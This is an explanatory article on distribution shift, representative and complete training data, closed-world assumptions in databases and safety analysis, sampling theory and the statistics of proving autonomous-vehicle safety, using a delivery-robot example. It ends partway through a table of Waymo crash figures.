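# Representative training data and distribution shift: why learned systems fail when their environment changes, and how closed-world assumptions limit the damage

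## What do "representative data", "distribution shift" and "closed world" mean?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers mostly match the recorded ones. They then use the model on cases that nobody has answered yet. How well it performs depends on how the new cases relate to the old ones. The two often differ, because the examples come from the past, from particular places, and from whatever was convenient to record. Statisticians call this problem distribution shift. Safety engineers face it when they ask whether they have thought of everything a machine might encounter.

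Suppose a company builds a small delivery robot and trains it in its own warehouse. The robot's camera produces an image, $x$, and each image has a right answer, $y$, which is to drive on, steer round the obstacle, or wait. Staff label tens of thousands of images with the right answer. After a year of good results, the company sends the robot onto public pavements.

### Training, testing and expected error

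The company sets aside some of its images at random as test data and trains the model on the rest, which are the training data. It uses the test data only at the end, to see how the model does on images it did not learn from. Deployment data are the images the camera takes in actual use, and usually nobody writes down the right answers for those.

To score a model $f$, the engineers choose a loss function $L$, which puts a price on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (A company worried about pedestrians would charge more for driving on when the robot should have waited.) The expected error, or risk, is the average loss over everything the robot might meet, with each case weighted by how often it occurs:

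$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[L(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution, meaning the frequencies with which the various combinations of image and right answer turn up. Nobody knows $P$ exactly. What the company can compute is the average over the $n$ cases it has, called the empirical risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If the robot gets 20 of 1,000 test images wrong, its empirical risk on the test data is 2%.

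Using that 2% to predict future performance requires assuming that cases are independent and identically distributed, usually shortened to "i.i.d." Under this assumption, the empirical risk converges on the true risk as the number of cases grows (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*). "Independent" means that one case carries no information about the next. A thousand frames from a single minute of video are far from independent, so they are much less useful than a thousand separate scenes. "Identically distributed" means that every case, including those the robot has not yet encountered, comes from the same $P$.

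Setting test images aside at random satisfies the second condition for the test, but not for the pavement. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the 2% is an estimate of the robot's error in the warehouse. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that people in the field describe good performance on held-out data as "generalization", a word that seems to imply more than good performance on further data of the same kind. They also quote the statistician David Hand, who thought the same-distribution assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Writing as statisticians in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) advise extreme care with any probability the model attaches to its answers if the process that produces the data changes between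 training and use.

The training distribution describes how often each kind of case appears in the data the model learned from, and the deployment distribution describes how often each kind appears where the model is used. Distribution shift is any difference between them.

### How the two distributions can differ

One can write the joint frequency of an image and an answer in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

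The first product is how often the image $x$ occurs times how often $y is the right answer for that image. The second is how often $y$ is the right answer overall times how often situations calling for $y$ look like $x$. The two products are equal. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) The warehouse has even artificial light, while the street has rain and low sun. The robot should still wait when a person stands in front of it in the rain, so the mix of images changes but the right answers don't. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but the model may not predict it.

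In label shift, by contrast, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose the warehouse takes on temporary staff before Christmas, so the robot has to wait far more often, although people in its path look the same as before. Suppose the model gets 20% of the "wait" images wrong and 1% of all others. When waiting is the right answer in 5% of cases, the risk is $0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or just under 2%. When waiting is right in half of all cases, the risk is 10.5%. The overall error rate has risen more than fivefold, although the model and its error rate on each kind of scene have not changed.

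Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. Two white stripes on the ground might mark a robot lane in the warehouse, where the right answer is to drive on, but the edge of a cycle path on the street, where the right answer is to wait. The two images could be identical. Unlike in the other two kinds of shift, the old data are now wrong rather than sparse, so training on more warehouse images would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

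These categories can overlap. When an image leaves the answer in doubt, a change in $P(y)$ also changes $P(y\mid x)$, by the rules of probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives a medical example under the heading of label shift. In an ordinary year a cough is no great worry, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the same cough suggested a coronavirus infection, because that disease had become a more common cause of coughs. A real change of environment also tends to bring several shifts at once, as the robot's move outdoors does.

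A fourth case is the arrival of new classes, which Tamang and colleagues count as concept shift and Valdenegro-Toro mentions under covariate shift. It is clearer to treat this case separately, using the idea of a distribution's support, which is the set of inputs it can produce. The warehouse floor was flat, so kerbs are outside the support of the training distribution, whereas rain could have appeared in a few images taken near the loading bay. There may be a right answer at a kerb, but no warehouse image contains any information about it, so the model's behaviour there depends on how it happens to extend patterns it learned from other things.

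Valdenegro-Toro shows the effect with a small model fitted to a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The model's predictions follow the curve inside that range but diverge from it outside.

Gaps can also lie in the middle of the data. Valdenegro-Toro calls these "holes" and gives the example of a collection of cat and dog photographs in which some breeds are missing. For the robot, a hole might be a wet floor in dim light, if the warehouse images show wet floors and dim light only separately. Almost every camera image is new in the sense that its pixels don't exactly match those of any earlier image. In practice, "support" therefore refers to kinds of input, and somebody has to decide which differences are big enough to make a new kind.

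### What "representative" can mean

People have used "representative" to mean many things, so it is ambiguous to say that the warehouse data are not representative of the pavement. Chasalow and Levy trace the word's use in statistics to 1895, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute. Kiaer wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with everything in proportion. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous because they believed calculation could not replace the observation of facts. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the method of sampling instead of the sample. In his sense, a representative method can produce a sample that is well out of proportion, as long as the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and can correct for it.

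Others have used "representative" to mean something closer to "typical". For their 1929 study *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, as a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but left its Black residents out of their results. In politics, a representative stands for other people, according to some theories by being like them. Chasalow and Levy find further uses in machine learning, where the word describes data that match a target population, a small subset that summarises a larger data set (whatever the larger set represents), and collections with equal numbers from every group of users. They advise that the word usually needs further explanation.

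Of these meanings, the two that matter most for a learned system are best called representativeness and completeness. Data are representative if they contain each kind of case about as often as it occurs in use. They are complete if they contain every relevant condition and combination of conditions, however rare. A data set can have one property without the other. A faithful sample of pavement images might contain no guide dogs, because guide dogs are rare. A collection with a thousand images of every condition on a list would contain plenty of guide dogs, but would greatly overstate how often the robot meets one. The company needs representative data for its 2% figure to be meaningful outdoors, and complete data so that the model doesn't have to guess at kerbs.

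A data set can lose either property over time. Pavements change, so data that matched them last year may not match them now. Completeness poses a further difficulty because someone has to list the relevant conditions.

### The closed-world assumption

When a train timetable lists no 9:15, passengers conclude that no train runs then. The timetable doesn't state this, but they are nearly always right. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named and formalized this kind of inference in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978). He used the example of an airline's records, where if no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. In general, users may take a positive fact to be false if they cannot prove it from the database.

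Reiter's second example shows why the closed-world assumption is useful. A school has four teachers and three students, and its database lists four facts of the form "this teacher teaches this student". Suppose someone asks which teachers do not teach student B. Ordinary logic gives no names, because a missing entry doesn't prove that a teacher doesn't teach B. To get an answer that way, the school would also have to store the eight negative facts, and in any realistic database the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers whom the database does not pair with B.

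The rule assumes that there are no gaps in our knowledge, a very strong premise that Reiter states openly. If the school does not know whether a certain teacher has a certain student, it cannot use the rule. The rule can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that a parcel is in aisle 1 or aisle 2, but not which. Neither location can be proved from the database, so the rule denies both, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of simpler databases, where no entry leaves such alternatives open. He thought the premise warranted in most applications. It usually is for timetables and flight records, because the company that keeps the list also decides which trains or flights exist, whereas nobody has that control over what is on a public pavement.

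The same pattern of reasoning turns up in ordinary classifiers, the models that sort inputs into classes. A typical classifier computes a score $\ell_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{p}(k\mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers only the classes on the list, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. Suppose the robot reaches a flooded underpass and should turn back, which is not one of its three possible answers. The model will still divide 100% between driving on, steering round and waiting, so a high probability for "drive on" means only that it scored higher than the other two. Valdenegro-Toro calls this the closed-set assumption: a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing nothing else. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) note in *Introduction to open-world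 AI* that when a new class appears, such as a new disease in medical images, the system assigns it to one of the classes it was trained on.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, ran into this problem when classifying insects. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes the project, which aimed to judge the health of streams by counting the species living in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 kinds of insect, and a classifier trained on photographs of them was right about 90% of the time. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also collects leaves and rubbish. The classifier therefore also needed novelty detection, which means recognizing things outside the 54 known kinds and is a separate task from telling those kinds apart. In 2011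 the group made a simple estimate of how well it could do this. With the threshold set so that known insects were mistaken for new ones at the same rate as new ones were mistaken for known, the error rate was 20%. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone solved this problem.

Safety analysis also makes a closed-world assumption, but here the list is in a document instead of a model. In what Dietterich calls "closed-world safety-critical design", engineers define the task and the operational design domain (the declared conditions in which the system is meant to work), list the known hazards, put a margin of safety around each, and then design a controller that respects the margins. The later steps treat the list as complete, so a hazard that nobody wrote down gets no margin.

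Engineers know that such lists have limits. The University of York's *Identifying hazards* acknowledges in its guidance on autonomous systems that nobody can prove an analysis has found every hazard. Developers can instead show enough confidence in how they searched. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that listing every conceivable driving situation is impossible. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, find that ISO 21448, an international standard for automated driving functions, rests on the assumption that a list can be complete enough before release, which they doubt. If the remaining danger consists of many very rare hazards, developers may deal with all the ones they have found and still release a vehicle with substantial risk. Koopman and Widen prefer the approach of another standard, UL 4600, which requires developers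 to keep collecting evidence from the field and correcting the system.

An open world is an environment that can produce things nobody listed in advance. Koopman and Widen give an example in which the training data and the hazard analysis could both be incomplete. If a training set contains too few people in yellow clothing, the model may not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or may not recognise a person there at all. A hazard analysis would almost certainly include "person in the road", but the analysts could sincerely believe they had covered that hazard without having listed clothing colour.

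## When can a training set represent the conditions a system will meet?

Random selection is attractive because it can produce representative data without a list of the features that matter. A random sample of people on the pavement would include about the right proportion in yellow jackets, even if nobody collecting it had thought about clothing. But random selection only works under certain conditions, and a company that trains a delivery robot will find some of them hard to meet.

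### The conditions for representative data

Someone must first be able to define the population. A national statistics office can often start from a register of residents or businesses. The robot company would need something like a list of every stretch of pavement at every hour the robot will work there. It could more or less write that list for one town over the coming month, but not for "wherever customers want deliveries over the next ten years", because some of those streets do not exist yet.

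Every member of the population also needs a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. The chances need not be equal. Suppose a town has 900 quiet streets and 100 busy ones, and the company tests the robot on 50 of each, chosen at random. The robot gets 1% of scenes wrong on quiet streets and 10% on busy ones, so its average error over the tested streets is 5.5%. But a quiet street had a 1 in 18 chance of selection and a busy one a 1 in 2 chance, so each tested quiet street should count for 18 streets and each busy one for two:

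$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s}\frac{L_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{50 \times 18 \times 0.01 + 50 \times 2 \times 0.10}{1000} = 1.9\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of streets, $s$ is the sample, $L_i$ is the error rate on street $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that street's chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. It fails if the test crew never visits steep streets, because no weight can make up for streets with no chance of selection. It also fails if nobody knows the chances, as is usual with data that people happened to record.

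The engineers must then hold out the test cases by a known random rule. Picking them by hand breaks this condition, and so does adjusting the model until its test score improves. Filming a street for ten minutes and dividing the frames at random between training and test sets also breaks it, though less obviously. Nearly every test frame then closely resembles a training frame, and the score mostly measures how well the model handles streets it has already seen.

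Random selection doesn't protect against changes that happen after the sample is taken. If the town puts scooter racks on its pavements a month after the survey, even a perfect sample from the survey won't represent the pavements the robot will use. The process that produces the cases therefore has to stay the same until the robot is in use, and for as long as the company relies on the test result.

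Finally, the data must record the variables that matter, and the labels must keep their meaning. If the right answer at a junction depends on a traffic light that the robot's camera can't see, two identical images may need different answers, and the proportion of such images that need "wait" will vary from junction to junction. The company would see concept shift between junctions although the traffic rules are the same everywhere. If one team of staff marks "wait" whenever a pedestrian is within two metres and a later team uses one metre, the label's meaning has changed, and an error rate measured against the old labels doesn't apply to the new ones.

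### What random selection can guarantee

Survey statisticians have worked out exactly what the conditions on selection achieve. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting familiar to national statistics offices, which usually estimate a total for a known population from a sample. The population $U$ has $N$ units. Each unit $i$ has known features $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which the statisticians learn only if the unit is in the sample. These values are all fixed, so the only randomness comes from two draws. The sampling design, or "p-design", draws a sample $s$ from the population and gives each unit a chance $\pi_i > 0$ of being selected. The "q-design" divides the sample into a training set $s_1$ and a test set $s_2$. Together, the two designs must make the test set a random sample of all the units outside the training set.

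A model trained on $s_1$ makes a prediction $\hat{y}_i$ for unit $i$. Zhang and colleagues define "representative training" as the case where, for every unit in the population,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i \mid i \text{ is a test case}] = \mathbb{E}[\hat{y}_i \mid i \text{ is outside the sample}]$$

The averages run over all the samples and splits that the two designs could have produced. On the left, unit $i$ is a test case, so the statisticians can compare the prediction with the truth, while on the right it is outside the sample and nobody knows its outcome. If the two averages agree, errors on test cases give a reasonable estimate of errors outside the sample.

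Their Lemma 1 identifies the designs that achieve this. Representative training holds for every possible learning method if and only if, for each unit and each training set that leaves it out,

$$\Pr(i \text{ is a test case} \mid s_1) = \frac{\pi_i - t_i}{1 - t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the overall chance that unit $i$ ends up in the training set, and the right-hand side is the chance that unit $i$ is a test case, given only that it is not in the training set. The condition is that this second chance must not depend on which other units are in the training set. The proof uses the fact that both sides of the definition average the same predictions over the same training sets, but each side has its own weights. The weights match exactly when the chance is constant, and if they don't match, some learning method will produce different averages. For one particular method, a weaker condition is enough.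 The chance only has to be uncorrelated with the method's predictions, but engineers may have no way to verify this.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a population of four units, which could be road crossings. The company draws two at random, trains on one and tests on the other. Each crossing has a 1/2 chance of being in the sample and a 1/4 chance of being the training crossing, so the right-hand side of the lemma is $(1/2-1/4)/(1-1/4)=1/3$. The left-hand side is also 1/3, because once the company has drawn the training crossing, each of the other three is equally likely to be the test crossing.

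If crossing 1 is the test case, the sample was {1,2}, {1,3} or {1,4}, so the model was trained on crossing 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/3. If crossing 1 is outside the sample, the sample was {2,3}, {2,4} or {3,4}. Either crossing in the sample could have been used for training, which gives six equally likely cases. Crossings 2, 3 and 4 are each the training crossing in two of these cases, so each again has probability 1/3. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will wait at crossing 1 for 10 seconds if trained on crossing 2, 20 seconds if trained on crossing 3 and 60 seconds if trained on crossing 4. The average prediction is 30 seconds whether crossing 1 is the test case or outside the sample.

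This no longer holds after a small change to the design. Suppose crossings 1 and 2 are on one street and crossings 3 and 4 are on another. To save walking, the survey team usually picks two crossings on the same street. It chooses {1,2} with a 40% chance, {3,4} with a 40% chance and each of the four mixed pairs with a 5% chance. Every crossing still has a 1/2 chance of selection, and the team still divides the pair at random. But when crossing 1 is the test case, the model has trained on its neighbour 80% of the time and the average prediction is 16 seconds, whereas when crossing 1 is outside the sample, those figures are 10% and 37 seconds. As with the film frames above, the test would check predictions quite unlike the ones the robot will use at crossings nobody surveyed.

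With a sound design the guarantee is strong, as a trial on real data confirms. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 satellite images, some of which showed coffee fields, as their population. They drew 200 at random, trained a simple classifier that copies the answers of the most similar known images, and used the sample to estimate its accuracy on the images outside it. Over 100 repetitions with each of six versions of the classifier, the average estimate was never more than 0.2 percentage points from the average true accuracy. A single sample was typically off by about one point or less. (The proof behind these estimates covers a classifier that picks its answer at random, using the model's probabilities. A classifier that always picks the likelier answer does not satisfy one of its conditions.)

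These estimates apply only to one fixed, finite population, in this case the 10,000 images. Next year's images of the same fields would be a different population, which the lemma does not cover. Similarly, the robot company could survey the town again every month, but each survey would give a sound figure only for the month that had just ended.

### Data that nobody sampled

Engineers build most large data sets from what some social system has already produced, such as web pages or ratings of films that people chose to watch. Nickel (2024), a researcher at Meta, calls this passive data collection in *No Free Delivery Service*. In active collection, engineers draw cases from the population they want to know about. Nickel agrees that a large enough test set collected actively gives a valid estimate of error without assumptions about the world. He examines whether passive data can do the same.

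In a table of film ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film, most entries are missing. The aim is to predict all of them, with every entry counting equally, but the recorded ratings cluster around popular films and busy users. Nickel assumes that the number of ratings per user and per film follows a power law, so the share with more than $k$ ratings shrinks roughly like $k^{-\alpha}$. Most users have few ratings and a handful have a great many. He treats question answering in the same way, with facts in place of ratings, because people write far more about some subjects than about others.

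Inferring the missing ratings from the recorded ones requires assuming some regularity. Nickel assumes only that the table has a rank of at most $k$, which roughly means that $k$ separate dimensions of taste explain all the ratings. In a table of rank 1, every rating is a user's enthusiasm times a film's appeal. If Alice gives film A a 2 and film B a 4, and Bob gives film A a 3, then Bob must give film B a 6. In a table of rank 2, Alice and Bob might differ in both how much they like comedy and how much they mind violence, so Bob's rating of film A is no longer enough to determine his rating of film B. In general, each user must have rated at least $k$ films that each have at least $k$ ratings from such users. Network scientists call the part of the data where this holds the $k$-core.

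Outside that core, infinitely many tables fit the recorded ratings perfectly but differ on the missing ones. Any test set consists of recorded ratings, which all these tables match, so the engineers can't use a test score to identify the true table. Giving some recorded ratings more weight doesn't help, because it adds no information about the missing ones. Nickel concludes that the usual method of training on some data and testing on the rest is invalid for most of such a system.

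The valid part shrinks quickly as tastes become more complicated. Using figures that match a well-known set of book ratings, Nickel calculates that the test would be valid for at most 58.8% of users if the table had rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. He also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to MovieLens, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. All of them matched the recorded ratings almost exactly, but on half of the missing ratings, two tables could differ by 23% to 49% of the whole range, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some groups more than others. At rank 60, the test would be valid for 67% of users who gave their occupation as technician, but only 14% of homemakers.

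Collecting more of the same data is a very slow remedy. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million users, it would take at least $2\times10^{21}$ more ratings on average before a randomly chosen user appeared. He recommends deliberately choosing new data points that enlarge the core.

Nickel accepts that tests remain valid within dense cores and for cases that follow the same frequencies as the recorded data. A film service that mostly needs to predict ratings for films its users already tend to watch is therefore in a much better position than one that needs the whole table. The result also depends on treating every table that fits the recorded data as equally likely. Someone who knows that ratings stop at five stars, or that people who share one taste often share others, can reasonably rule out many of those tables.

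Survey statisticians average over the samples they might have drawn from one fixed world. Nickel instead keeps the data set fixed and averages over the worlds that might have produced it, which is a harder standard to meet. A small random sample of the ratings table would also leave most users outside the core, yet a survey statistician could use it to estimate a model's average error quite well. Nickel's theorem is therefore best read as a limit on what engineers can know from passive data with few assumptions, and a model that nobody can validate in this way may still be good.

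### Stationarity and ergodicity

A ratings table is fixed, but a robot learns in one period and works in the next. Using the past as a sample of the future requires assumptions about how the process behaves over time, and two properties of that process matter most.

A process is stationary if its frequencies, including the frequencies of whole sequences of events, are the same whenever one looks. It is ergodic if a single long record covers everything the process can do, in the right proportions. In an ergodic process the average along one record therefore approaches the average over all possible records:

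$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

A process can have the first property without the second. Suppose someone has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. They pick one at random, discard the other, and flip the chosen coin forever. Before the pick, the chance of heads is 50% on every flip, so the process is stationary. But the share of heads in the record will approach either 90% or 10%, not 50%. Even a million flips would provide a precise estimate of only the chosen coin's bias, and no information about the discarded coin.

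The robot's year of data from one warehouse is like a long record of flips of one coin. Another year there would improve the estimate of the robot's error in that building but not in any other. If the robot stays in that warehouse and the warehouse doesn't change, the data is an excellent guide to its future performance, even if other buildings are different.

Learning from data has a firm mathematical basis when the distribution is fixed. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) contains a standard proof that, as the data grow without limit, a model chosen to minimize its training error will reach the lowest risk available to any model of its type. The proof requires an unchanging distribution, bounded losses, and a limit on how flexible that type of model is. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) calls stationarity an unavoidable assumption of statistical forecasts and adds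 that the training data should cover all the relevant states that occur in testing.

Ergodicity guarantees that a long enough record will represent a process's long-run behavior, but it doesn't determine how long the record must be. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that the ergodic theorem would be enough for its proofs to show that learning eventually succeeds, but that a rate requires a stronger assumption. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) uses one such assumption, that wherever the process starts, its distribution after $t$ steps is within $C\rho^t$ of its long-run distribution, for some $\rho$ below 1. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the gap is below 0.1% after ten steps, so the starting point hardly matters by then. With $\rho=0.99$, getting that close takes nearly 700 steps, so a record of a few thousand consecutive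 steps contains only a handful of nearly independent observations.

Some theorists do without such assumptions. In online learning, a method makes a prediction, receives the right answer and adjusts. Its guarantees typically compare it with the best fixed rule in hindsight, but that rule may be poor, so a method can meet the guarantee and still make many errors. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) works out how much a trained model changes when its data change, without assuming that the data are random. Turning such a result into an expected error on future cases still requires an assumption about where those cases come from.

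### Can samples from a complex system represent its future?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no such assumption is true for the most important systems. They argue this in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) and kept the core argument in the 2025 second edition. Their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) contains the most formal statement about sampling.

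Landgrebe and Smith's argument starts from what they call complex systems, which include people, languages and societies. The elements of such a system change over time and affect one another in ways that depend on context. The system never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith infer that complex systems are not ergodic, and therefore that the deployment distribution will differ from the training distribution. A small error in testing then does not guarantee future performance. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces. In a passage on language from their book, which the computer scientist William Rapaport quotes, they write that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

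The step from "not ergodic" to "the distribution will differ" is weak. Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic if its average over time never settles, or if it settles on a value that depends on how the process started. The two coins are non-ergodic in the second sense, yet the past flips of the chosen coin have exactly the same distribution as its future flips. The guarantee fails if the process changes or if the company moves the robot to another building, but a process can be non-ergodic without either happening.

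The essay itself illustrates the gap with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 131 times the original stake because a few players have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but the rounds are independent and follow the same odds, so anyone with a long enough record could learn those odds and forecast the whole distribution of outcomes. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the difficulty comes from the ways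 real systems change, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish it.

They also express the mismatch as $\mathcal{D}_1\cup\mathcal{D}_0\neq\mathcal{D}_0$, where $\mathcal{D}_0$ stands for training and $\mathcal{D}_1$ for deployment, and claim that this will always hold for human intelligence and its environment. Read as a statement about sets, the formula means that deployment includes something absent from training. This is very likely true of any busy street, but the condition is weak, because a single new style of jacket would satisfy it and the robot might cope with that well.

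Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the sampling argument applies only to models built by statistical learning from examples. He thinks a more cautious claim would be that statistical models alone won't suffice, or that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems fully. He also asks why a model has to be complete. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, which doesn't require a mathematical proof that it will have none. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that computers can partly emulate complex systems such as the weather. But people plan harvests and flights around weather forecasts, so a partial model can be good enough for many purposes.

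### The wider claim that general AI is impossible

The point about sampling is part of a much larger argument. Landgrebe and Smith define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They hold that building it requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. Such an emulation would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave, and they argue that no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain. They therefore conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

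One could accept everything Landgrebe and Smith write about sampling and still reject this conclusion, because it also depends on the premise that a machine must emulate the brain. Rapaport denies that premise. He argues that people differ in intelligence, so a machine would only have to come within the human range, and could do so without reproducing anyone's brain. He also argues that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved the impossibility they claim. When mathematicians call a problem unsolvable, as with the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it will ever stop), they can derive a contradiction from the assumption that someone has solved it. Landgrebe and Smith instead point out that no known method works and that eminent physicists doubted one would be found. In Rapaport's view, this shows at most that people currently don't know how to model such systems.

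In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI systems' rising scores on standard tests are unreliable, partly because test questions and answers have leaked into training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. This failure to keep test cases separate from training cases is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it is poor evidence of what machines can't do, because a system may still have an ability that a leaked test measures badly.

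Leaked answers can't explain the strongest results as of late 2026. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, including famous ones, whose solutions were in no training set because nobody had found them. The book also argues, in a section called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", that nobody can collect representative samples of human dialogue to train on. Nobody has collected them, but chatbots now hold long and useful conversations on almost any subject. No system yet matches people at everything, so AGI could still prove impossible. But machines have gained a wide range of abilities without a predictive model of the brain, and the argument that AGI is impossible depended on their needing one.

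These successes don't count in the same way against the narrower point about sampling, because mathematics is unusually stable. A theorem that was true when a model was trained is still true when someone uses the model. Pavements, markets and slang do change, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that a low test error doesn't guarantee good performance after they have changed. But they go too far in treating this as a reason why the past can't be an adequate sample at all. A town is a complex system, yet most of its kerbs will be in the same place next month. Whether the past is an adequate sample depends on how much has changed and whether the change affects the task.

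## How much data is needed to cover rare situations?

Even in a town where nothing ever changed, the robot company would have to decide how long to test, because some dangerous situations are so rare that a long test may contain none of them. If a test finds no failures, the company can use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. It can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the share of future cases that will be of a kind not yet seen. Both methods assume that the cases are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

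### What a clean record can show

Suppose the robot crosses a road $n$ times without a failure, and every crossing carries the same unknown chance $p$ of failing. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable fluke. Engineers commonly rule out any $p$ that would have made the record less than 5% likely, so the largest $p$ they can't rule out satisfies

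$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean crossings, the company can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails at most 0.3% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 crossings aren't enough to show that.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, driverless cars must drive about 275 million miles ($3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$) without a death to show that their death rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

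That is the best case. With one death along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to some 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still. If $H$ is the human death rate and the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction $A$, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the necessary mileage comes to

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2H}\,(1.645+0.842)^2$$

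The first constant limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars better to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles to show, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to show because $A$ is squared. If the cars halved the death rate, the formula would give about 1.1 billion miles, though the formula is only approximate with so few deaths.

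Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven a comparable distance, mostly with paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to the Chinese news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026).

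Passing 275 million miles doesn't show how Waymo's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. The bound requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths as a separate category. It says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The benchmarks also differ, since Kalra and Paddock used all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas.

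The record is much more informative about serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death over the same distance, and its own cars had about three. They had none in three of the five areas, so the rule of three applies directly there. The rates below are per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound from zero crashes | Human benchmark |
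|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

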